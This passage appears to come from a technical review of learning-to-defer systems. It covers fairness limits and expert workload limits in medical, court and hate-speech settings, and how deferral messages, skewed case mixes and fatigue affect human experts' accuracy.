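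The last test applied two fairness limits at once to the task of labelling 24,802 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The share labelled hate speech could differ by at most 10 percentage points between tweets in African-American English and other tweets, and the share labelled offensive by at most 1 point. The system met both limits, and the 1-point limit reduced accuracy more.

With the limit on offensive labels, the system's results closely resembled the human labellers'. Charusaie and Samadi infer that a good strategy is to let a person decide whether a tweet in African-American English is offensive. Such a system may achieve fairness by sending the expert a large share of one group's cases, which a workload limit could prevent.

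None of the three tests included a workload limit, and the published charts show accuracy and group differences but not deferral rates. The theorem covers equalised odds and a workload limit together, but these experiments don't show how much accuracy or fairness a court would lose by imposing both.

The theory also assumes that the expert is equally accurate however many cases they receive. If the court raises the limit from 10% to 30%, estimates from the old records may overstate the busier judge's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops this assumption. Its system handles cases in sequence with a limit on the expert's involvement, and the expert's performance changes with the accumulated workload.

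### Whether a gate can learn from defer-or-keep labels

A simpler way to respect a workload limit is to label each past case "defer" or "keep", depending on what the system should have done, and train a gate to predict the labels. Charusaie and Samadi argue that such a gate is not guaranteed to perform well on new cases, however many labels it learns from. Each label reduces two pieces of information, whether the model was right and whether the expert was right, to one.

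Suppose the label is "defer" only when the expert was right and the model was wrong. The table shows two courts where the available features don't help predict whether the expert or the model will be right.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 2/3 |
| Only the judge right | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cases labelled "defer" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Error rate if the judge decides everything | 0 | 2/3 |
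| Error rate if the model decides everything | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Court 1 should defer every case and Court 2 should defer none, but their labels are statistically identical, so a gate trained on the labels alone will be wrong in at least one court. (The paper gives the model's error rate in Court 1 as 2/3. It should be 1/3, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Charusaie and Samadi find a similar pair of courts for each of the four fixed ways of labelling cases where the model and the expert are both right or both wrong.

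The result depends on those labels being fixed. If the designer tosses a coin for every tie, two-thirds of the cases in Court 1 are labelled "defer", compared with one-third in Court 2. A gate that follows the majority label in each court is then right in both. In general, the share labelled "defer" is one half plus half of the expert's accuracy minus the model's. That is also enough to rank cases under a workload limit, but not to equalise odds, because the label doesn't record whether the right answer was positive or negative.

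Charusaie and Samadi describe losing information as a drawback of "in-processing" methods, which build the limits into training. The 2018 method is one of these, but the argument doesn't apply to it because its loss function keeps the model's error and the expert's error on each case separate, and the gate learns from both. If every error adds 1 to the loss, deferring everything in Court 1 has an average loss of 0, compared with 1/3 for keeping everything. In Court 2 the averages are 2/3 and 1/3, so training would favour the right policy in each court.

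The criticism is more relevant to Yin and colleagues, whose networks learn to imitate an integer program's abstentions and reversals. Their main method has no expert, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. But their labels also leave out information, since an abstention that prevented an error gets the same label as one that served only to even out the groups.

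## Training with a fairness term when expert time is limited

Two later systems keep the 2018 approach of training on the whole system's loss with a fairness term and add limits on human work. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) extends the method to a team of experts with different biases and costs. Zhang and colleagues train a separate model for each patient group and require the models to handle a minimum share of the cases.

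### Choosing a committee from many experts

Keswani and colleagues treat the classifier as one more member of the team. For each case, the gate gives every member a weight between 0 and 1. If x is the total weight of the members who answer "yes", the system's probability of "yes" is

e^x / (e^x + e^(1−x)),

which is above one half when x is above 0.5. This is a weighted vote as long as the weights sum to one, but the method doesn't require that. If one member with a weight of 0.6 answers "yes" and another with a weight of 0.9 answers "no", the system's answer is "yes".

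Training minimises

α₁ × the classifier's own loss + α₂ × the loss of the team's answer.

The first term lets the classifier start learning before the gate does. Without it, the gate might learn not to use the classifier while the classifier's answers are still almost random. Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest keeping α₁ at 1 and raising α₂ gradually from 0 towards 1.

Keswani and colleagues offer two fairness terms. The balanced version adds up the average loss of each group, so a small group counts as much as a large one. The minimax version minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Both need group labels only during training. Neither aims for equalised odds, because neither compares false positive or false negative rates. The researchers note that a designer could use an equalised-odds penalty instead.

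They also state a theorem that, with two groups, the minimax solution never has a larger difference in loss than the solution with the lowest average loss. Their proof breaks down when the group with the higher loss makes up more than half the population. Suppose group A is 90% of the population and training can reach only two systems:

| | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Average loss | Difference |
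|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.460 | 0.40 |
| System 2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.447 | 0.07 |

The minimax version selects system 1 because its highest loss is 0.50, compared with 0.51 for the other system, even though the difference between the groups is much larger in system 1. If the loss were convex in the classifier and the gate together, a compromise between the two systems would do better than both. The loss is not necessarily convex, because it depends on the classifier's answer multiplied by its weight.

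Keswani and colleagues limit the experts' work in three ways:

- a charge for each expert, proportional to the expert's cost and weight
- a committee of at most k members per case, drawn at random in proportion to their weights
- dropout, which ignores each expert on a random share of the training cases so that the gate doesn't rely on one star

None of these fixes the deferral rate. In the main experiment, the classifier received about 5% of the weight. In a committee of five, people would therefore fill 4.75 seats on average, and at least 95% of cases would need a human answer.

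### Results with simulated and real annotators

That experiment used about 25,000 tweets, which the system had to classify as offensive or not. Of the 20 simulated experts, 15 were less accurate on tweets in African-American English and five were less accurate on other tweets. The table shows the average accuracy over 100 repetitions.

| | African-American English | Other tweets | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
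| Classifier alone | 96% | 86% | 89% |
| Team, no fairness term | 97% | 89% | 92% |
| Team, balanced | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| Team, minimax | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Minimax, committee of five | 98% | 97% | 98% |

The minimax term almost closed the accuracy gap by improving results for the group that had been worse off. But, as with the subgroup accuracies in the 2018 experiments, this doesn't establish equalised odds.

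The simulated experts also made their errors independently, although people tend to find the same cases difficult. Independent errors make committees unusually reliable. Five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time.

Keswani and colleagues also tested this with real people. They paid 170 crowdworkers to label 1,471 tweets, with about ten labels for each tweet. The workers were right 77% of the time on average, and individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%. Of the 170, 75 were more accurate on tweets in African-American English and 92 on the other tweets.

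| | African-American English | Other tweets | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Team, no fairness term | 83% | 87% | 85% |
| Team, balanced | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Team, minimax | 83% | 87% | 85% |

The team was more accurate than the classifier, but the fairness terms made no measurable difference. The trained gate didn't clearly help either, since a majority vote of the workers who had labelled each tweet was right about 87% of the time. If ten workers were each 77% accurate and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time, so these workers must have shared many of their errors, or disagreed with the reference labels in the same way.

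Small committees did worse than the classifier alone, and it took about 60 members to match it. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to having too few labels from each worker. Another likely reason is that only about ten of the 170 workers had labelled any given tweet, so a committee of five drawn evenly from all 170 would include an average of 0.3 people who had labelled it. This test used neither expert charges nor dropout, so it provides little evidence that the limits on work are practical with real people.

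Training also required reliable reference labels. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) studies the harder situation where the only labels come from the same fallible experts who later receive the deferred cases.

### A separate model for each patient group

Zhang and colleagues' system, PecMan, classifies medical images. Its training has three steps:

1. Train a shared network, the backbone, that turns each image into a list of numerical features. Its loss combines accuracy with a fairness weighting.
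2. Freeze the backbone and train a final classification layer for each group, using only that group's images.
3. Train a gate, which weights each group's model and the clinician, and a consolidator, which combines the weighted answers into one. This step uses the fairness weighting again, together with a limit on human involvement.

The fairness weighting comes from a loss that Luo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FairVision* for eye disease screening. It multiplies each case's loss by

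(1 − c) × individual weight + c × group weight.

The individual weight is larger for cases with a high loss, and the group weight is larger for groups whose loss distribution differs from the overall one. The setting c is 0.5 in the first and third steps and 0 in the second, where all the cases come from one group.

The group weight doesn't always favour the worse-served group, because a group with unusually low losses also differs from everyone else. Suppose group A is 70% of patients and has a loss of 0.2 on every case, while group B has a loss of 0.6. If the difference between distributions is measured as the average distance the losses would have to move to make them match, it is 0.12 for group A and 0.28 for group B. The formula gives them weights of 0.46 and 0.54. Swapping the two groups' losses would leave these weights unchanged. With two groups, this measure gives more weight to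 the smaller one, or equal weights if they are the same size.

### How the gate limits the clinician's work

The limit requires the models' total weight per case, averaged over the training cases, to be at least ε. Zhang and colleagues describe ε as the minimum share of cases that the models handle.

As written, though, the formula doesn't cap the clinician's share. The weights need not sum to one, and the system uses every member whose weight rounds up to 1. In one published example, the weights are 0.73 and 0.82 for the two models and 0.57 for the clinician. The models' weights total 1.55, well above any possible ε, and the system still uses the clinician. If every case were like this, the clinician would see all of them and the limit would still be met.

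The control worked in a test on skin images, where the gate assigned 49.3% of the cases to the models against a target of 50%. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) describes a safer formulation, which sets the target for the share of cases the AI decides alone.

PecMan doesn't need a patient's group label when in use, because the gate chooses a model based on the image. In the same test, it sent 14.6% of all cases to the model for the other sex, or about three in ten of the cases the models handled. This did limited harm because each model also performed adequately on the other group. The 2018 method could also work without group labels when in use if it had a trained gate instead of separate thresholds.

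The clinician's answer also isn't always final, unlike in the 2018 method. In one example, the clinician and the model for men both called a woman's skin lesion malignant. The gate used the clinician and the model for women. That model called the lesion benign, and the consolidator correctly chose benign. Combining answers this way can correct a clinician's mistake, but it isn't deferral, and it still takes the clinician's time.

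### What the fairness bound covers

Zhang and colleagues present a bound on the difference in average loss between groups, which they describe as a trade-off between fairness and coverage. For each case, they compare the loss under the gate with the loss of the best available decision-maker, whether a model or the clinician. The excess is the allocation error. The bound is

difference between groups ≤ difference in their best achievable losses + the largest average allocation error in any group.

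Coverage doesn't appear in it. A workload limit matters only if it stops the gate from choosing the best decision-maker, which raises the allocation error. Suppose two groups are equally large, the clinician's loss is 0.05 for everyone, and the model's loss is 0.10 in group A and 0.30 in group B.

| Who goes to the clinician | Coverage | Loss in A | Loss in B | Difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
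| Everyone | 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Group A | 50% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nobody | 100% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The two rows with 50% coverage have very different bounds, so a hospital can't use the bound to find out how much fairness a given amount of expert time allows.

Perfect allocation doesn't guarantee fairness either. In the earlier loan example, the most accurate system had no allocation error but a gap of 50 points between groups. This is consistent with the bound because the groups' best achievable losses also differed by 50 points.

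### The benchmark on medical images

Zhang and colleagues compared PecMan with other methods on a benchmark they call FairHAI, which uses four public image datasets. One baseline is their reimplementation of the 2018 method, with a single classifier and a fairness penalty.

| | Groups | Simulated clinician's accuracy | 2018 method | PecMan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | sex | 98% | 93.61 | 97.21 |
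| CMMD (mammograms) | age | 92% up to age 55, 98% above | 88.57 | 89.70 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | sex | 95% | 91.47 | 93.54 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | race | 95% | 90.84 | 92.22 |

The scores in the last two columns are based on the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The equity-scaled AUC lowers this figure when groups differ:

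overall AUC / (1 + the sum of each group's distance from the overall AUC).

If the overall AUC is 0.90 and the groups have 0.92 and 0.86, the result is 0.90 / 1.06 = 0.85. Zhang and colleagues calculated this value at coverage levels from 0% to 100% and reported the area under the resulting curve, multiplied by 100.

Equalised odds is measured on decisions, but the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in one group rises by 0.1, the AUC within that group stays the same, but a shared threshold may flag more of its healthy patients. We therefore can't tell from PecMan's results whether it satisfies equalised odds better than the 2018 method. *FairEnc* (2026), which detects glaucoma, reports both the equity-scaled AUC and an equalised-odds measure, the larger of the differences in true positive and false positive rates.

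The equity-scaled AUC also rises when a system becomes more accurate for everyone, and this accounts for most of PecMan's advantage. On HAM10000, its lead over the 2018 method was 3.60 points with the equity scaling and 3.66 without it. Dividing the unscaled score by the scaled one gives a rough estimate of the differences between groups. These were about 0.4 points for both methods on HAM10000, and 3.8 points for the 2018 method and 3.6 for PecMan on CMMD. On MIMIC-CXR, PecMan was more accurate but apparently less equal, with differences of 0.9 points compared with 0.1 for the 2018 method.

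The published results contain at least one error. An ordinary classifier on CheXpert scores higher with the equity scaling (91.56) than without it (91.21), which is impossible under the formula.

Zhang and colleagues compared the deferral methods at the same levels of coverage, so the workload limit can't explain PecMan's lead. PecMan was ahead even at 0% coverage, where every case goes to the clinician, because it combined the clinician's answers with those of its models. The team also tested a version with a single fair model and a gate that chose either that model or the clinician. PecMan did better, but the two systems differed in both the number of models and the ability to combine answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

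The simulated clinicians make combining answers look especially useful. Zhang and colleagues created them by reversing correct labels at random, so a clinician was as likely to misread an obvious case as a difficult one, and a model can easily correct mistakes on obvious cases. The researchers acknowledge that real clinicians' errors depend on the difficulty of the case and the circumstances.

Random errors also remove much of the reason for learning to defer. On three of the four datasets, the clinician was equally accurate on every kind of case, so the 2018 method had no pattern of expert weaknesses to learn. The clinician's accuracy varied by kind of case only on CMMD, where PecMan's lead was smallest.

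### Sharing the cases among experts

A few experts in a team may receive most of the deferred cases, which *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes as a problem in many real-world settings. Nguyen and colleagues point out that radiologists are usually paid a fixed amount, so the most accurate ones would do more work for the same pay.

The method sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert and for the AI. During training, it estimates the probability that each decision-maker is the right choice for each case. It then changes these probabilities as little as possible so that each decision-maker's average falls within its limits, and trains the gate on the adjusted probabilities.

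The adjustment multiplies each expert's probabilities by a factor, then rescales the probabilities for each case to sum to one. Suppose expert 1 has a probability of 0.8 on one case and 0.6 on another, and expert 2 has the remaining 0.2 and 0.4. Without the adjustment, expert 1 would get both cases. To give each expert half the work, the method multiplies expert 1's probabilities by 0.41. After rescaling, expert 1's probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so expert 2 gets the second case, where expert 1's advantage was smaller.

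Nguyen and colleagues also tried a penalty on the squared distance from a target coverage of 20%. Coverage was zero with a penalty weight of 1 and 100% with a weight of 50, and searching between those weights didn't produce a successful run. This is direct evidence for Schreuder and Chzhen's concern that a penalty can fail to control the expert's workload, although the penalty was different and the task had many categories.

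They tested the limits on tissue images labelled by three real people, with the AI meant to decide a quarter of the cases.

| | Accuracy alone | Share without individual limits | Share with equal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 91% | 17% | 26% |
| Expert 2 | 87% | 12% | 23% |
| Expert 3 | 99% | 46% | 26% |
| AI | 82% | 25% | 24% |
| Whole system | | 97.4% accurate | 96.4% accurate |

Equal limits cut the best expert's work by more than two-fifths and reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. On another set of images with eight experts, equal limits improved accuracy, because without them the gate relied on the expert who had done best in training, and that expert did less well on new images.

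Capacity limits set in training don't help when staff change from day to day. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore apply each expert's limit when they assign cases. One model estimates the chance that each expert will be right on each case, and an optimisation program then finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors across the whole batch. If an analyst is away, the designer sets that analyst's capacity to zero without retraining. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, this method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the baselines. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier separately from the gate so that the classifier still works if the experts are unavailable, as with the stopped gradient in the 2018 method.

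When cases arrive one at a time, assignments cannot be optimised as a batch. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the most accurate assignment subtracts a fixed amount from each decision-maker's expected accuracy and chooses whoever has the highest result. Post-processing under a budget uses the same kind of deduction. Wu et al.'s method adjusts the deduction after each case. If a doctor should receive 10% of cases, each case she gets lowers her score by 0.45, and each case that goes elsewhere restores 0.05 until the deduction is gone. In their tests, the actual shares stayed close to the targets, and the assignments were more accurate than random ones with the same shares. But the method assumes that the true outcome is known immediately, which is rarely true in medicine or the courts.

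Nguyen and colleagues judge assignments by accuracy, as do Wu and colleagues, while Alves and colleagues use the cost of errors. Neither goal prevents an equal division of work from widening the gap between groups. Suppose one doctor misses 10% of illnesses in both groups, while another misses 10% in group A and 30% in group B. If the first doctor sees every deferred patient, the groups have equal false negative rates. If the doctors share the patients evenly at random, group B's rate rises to 20%. When half the deferred patients come from each group, sending group A to the second doctor and group B to the first keeps both the workloads and the error rates equal. But a system will search for that arrangement only if its objective or constraints include fairness.

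## When the choice of deferred cases changes the expert's accuracy

Methods that learn from an expert's past decisions usually assume that the expert would have decided each case the same way if the system had deferred it. This was true in the 2018 experiments because the experts were small neural networks. A person may answer differently after learning that a model deferred the case, after seeing many similar cases, or at the end of a tiring day. In experiments with volunteers and clinicians, such changes have altered error rates by around 10 percentage points.

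### Telling people that the model has deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online volunteers whether 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred all of the photographs. Each volunteer saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

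Volunteers were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this message led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. Average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 57.8% when volunteers were shown the model's prediction.

The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. People and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Most volunteers therefore already agreed with the model's correct predictions, so fewer people could benefit from seeing them.

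Bondi and colleagues warned that these results might not hold for other tasks, and a later study of clinicians found a less favourable effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which are treated differently. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. With AI, 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that were mostly wrong, while the other 125 saw every prediction.

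The table covers only the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought false positives back to their original level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. The rise in false negatives was statistically significant, although the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

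After the three cases without AI, the 134 clinicians who would see deferrals had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues think that some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. The false negative rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups differed in age, sex and profession. Every clinician completed the cases without AI first, so the order could also account for some of the change.

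### When most deferred cases have the same answer

A deferral rule also determines the mix of cases the expert sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training cases were positive. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred 10% of all X-rays but a much larger share of the positive ones. A rule based only on the classifier's confidence deferred 48.3% of the positive cases, one that also estimated the expert's errors deferred 46%, and the method from *Who Should Predict?*, which trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, deferred 38.1%.

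If collapsed lungs are equally rare among new patients, about 32 of 1,000 X-rays show one. The system defers 100 of the 1,000, and 12 to 16 of those are positive. The radiologist therefore sees a higher share of positives than in the full set, but most of the deferred X-rays are still negative.

A class that was rare in training can dominate the deferred cases only if it is more common when the model is used. This could happen if a hospital trained a model on general patients and then used it in a lung clinic. Pesenti and colleagues reproduced this mismatch on three other data sets by reducing one class's share of the training data. On photographs of galaxies, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third.

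They then tested whether such a mix affects people's decisions. They recruited 300 online participants and kept the 226 who had left the browser tab at most once. Each participant sorted 150 galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants knew that an AI model had deferred these images, but were not told the proportions or whether their answers were right. The table gives average accuracy. The two figures marked "about" follow from the published averages.

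| | Balanced (75 smooth, 75 non-smooth) | Mostly smooth (135 and 15) | Mostly non-smooth (15 and 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 72 | 81 |
| Accuracy on smooth galaxies | 72% | 62% | 79% |
| Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | about 78% | 86% | about 65% |
| Accuracy on all galaxies | 75% | 65% | 66% |

Participants did worst on whichever class was more common. In the balanced condition, the odds of a right answer were 2.2 times as high for smooth galaxies as in the mostly smooth condition, and 1.9 times as high for non-smooth galaxies as in the mostly non-smooth condition.

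Participants could tell the two kinds of galaxy apart about equally well in all three conditions. With both classes weighted equally, average accuracy was 75%, 74% and 72%, and Pesenti and colleagues found no significant overall difference in their statistical model. Accuracy on all 150 images fell by about 10 percentage points because people made more errors on the common class and fewer on the rare one.

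### Two explanations for the errors

Pesenti and colleagues favour a test-taker's effect as the explanation. A student who has answered "A" to several questions in a row may start to doubt that the next answer can also be "A", and change a correct answer to "B". Research on airport security and breast screening has found a prevalence effect, in which people often miss things they rarely see, but that would make accuracy lowest for the rare class, the opposite of what happened here.

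The participants' answers suggest that they expected a more even mix. In the mostly smooth condition, 90% of the galaxies were smooth, but the accuracy figures imply that participants called only 57% of all the galaxies smooth. With the error rates from the balanced condition, they would have called 67% smooth. In the mostly non-smooth condition, they called 39% smooth, compared with the 27% expected from those error rates.

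Pesenti and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis of when participants switched from one answer to the other. In both unbalanced conditions, a switch was more likely to be a mistake if it followed a longer run of identical answers. The balanced condition did not show this pattern.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy would decline even if nobody paid attention to runs. In the mostly smooth condition, long runs usually consist of "smooth" answers, so they end with a switch to "non-smooth". Only about 20% of the "non-smooth" answers in that condition were right. If every answer were independent of the previous one, the accuracy of a switch would still fall from about 64% after a single answer to 43% after a run of five.

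Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since accuracy didn't change significantly between the first, second and third blocks of 50 images. But the participants were not experts, and a radiologist who knows how rare a disease is may react differently to an unusual mix of cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined this question in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Breast radiologists read a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it.

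### Experts who tire

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* treats the expert's accuracy as a curve that depends on how many cases the expert has received in a session. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m))).

Here n is the number of cases so far, m is the number at which half the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. With a peak of 100%, a floor of 70%, k = 0.1 and m = 40, accuracy is 96% after 20 cases, 85% after 40 and 74% after 60.

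The deferral rule uses this count as well as the case itself, so it can leave a borderline case to the model when the expert is tired. Because each deferral makes the expert slightly less accurate on later cases, the rule is trained by trial and error on whole sessions, with penalties that increase whenever the expert's workload goes above an upper limit or below a lower one.

The next table compares this system with a version of the 2018 method on small photographs in 100 categories. The scores are accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. Both systems were trained with the type of expert they were tested with.

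| Simulated expert | 2018 method | Fatigue-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires normally | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires quickly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

Accounting for fatigue made little difference with a steady expert but added 5 points with one who tired quickly. The method also did better than its competitors when the simulated expert followed a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. However, the simulation makes every case equally tiring and lets the expert recover only between sessions.

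### Tracking an expert's recent record

Mou and colleagues use a recurrent neural network as the gate, without assuming a particular curve. The network keeps a memory of earlier cases, including whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome. As the expert's accuracy falls, the gate leaves more cases to the model.

One test of the gate replayed, in their original order, the real answers of three people who had each labelled 200 photographs. The gate raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over a standard gate, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. The three people had answered without any AI involved, so the test can't show how they would have reacted to seeing only the deferred photographs.

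Most of the improvement came from learning when each person usually became less accurate. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding all information about the expert's recent mistakes lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. This information helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

Once a gate stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no data on whether the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case occasionally to check. The system in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* does this by choosing at random, on a small share of cases, from all the possible predictions and the available experts. Under certain assumptions, its total extra loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed rule, grows no faster than T^(2/3). Halving the bound on the average extra loss therefore requires eight times as many cases. A court could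 hardly accept this system, since some defendants would receive a random prediction.

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids random checks when the experts are forecasters. The system learns from past records how the forecasts move together, so consulting one forecaster also updates its estimates for the others. This method would be less useful for judges whose mistakes are unrelated.

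### What this could mean for fairness

These studies varied the messages, the mix of classes or the workload, but did not test whether these changes affect demographic groups differently. Any consequence for the 2018 and 2021 methods is therefore inferred.

The main risk with the 2018 method is that its penalty depends on error rates from before deployment. Suppose a hospital trains a system on doctors' past decisions, and the equalised-odds gap is zero when the system defers 10% of the ill patients in group A and 40% of those in group B. Once the system is in use, the doctors' false negative rate on deferred patients rises by 11 points in both groups, as it did overall in Jabbour and colleagues' study. The whole system's false negative rate then rises by 1.1 points in group A and 4.4 points in group B, creating a gap of 3.3 points even though the doctors' own rate rose equally in both groups.

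If the expert's error rate changes by the same amount for both groups, the gap between the groups' error rates changes by that amount multiplied by the difference in their deferral rates among people with the same true outcome. If those deferral rates are equal, the gap does not change. The 2018 method can learn unequal deferral rates to counteract an expert's bias, and in the 2021 method the designer can choose them.

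The hospital could retrain the system on decisions doctors made after deployment. But the new gate would defer different patients, which might change the doctors' error rates again.

Schreuder and Chzhen's guarantees would still hold, because they cover only the model's own decisions. But setting a deferral rate for each group changes the mix of cases the expert sees. Suppose 70% of the deferred applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 30% in group B. If the bank defers 100 applicants from each group, half of them would repay. If it defers 100 from group A and 300 from group B, only 40% would. Loan officers who reacted like the galaxy participants would then approve more of the applicants who would default. The change in the experiment was much larger, from 50% to 10%, so the effect here could be too small to notice.

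Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning experts that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. This would take almost no effort, but they haven't tested whether it works. The bank could also add ordinary applications to even out the mix, though this would give its loan officers more work. Balancing 90 likely defaulters and 10 likely repayers would take another 80 likely repayers.

Adapting to fatigue could affect groups differently. If a clinic sees most of its group B patients in the afternoon, when the doctor is tired, a fatigue-aware rule would leave more of them to the model. That helps them if the model is more accurate than a tired doctor, but they would still have less access to a rested doctor than group A. Neither the fatigue-aware method nor Mou and colleagues' gate includes a fairness condition that would account for this.
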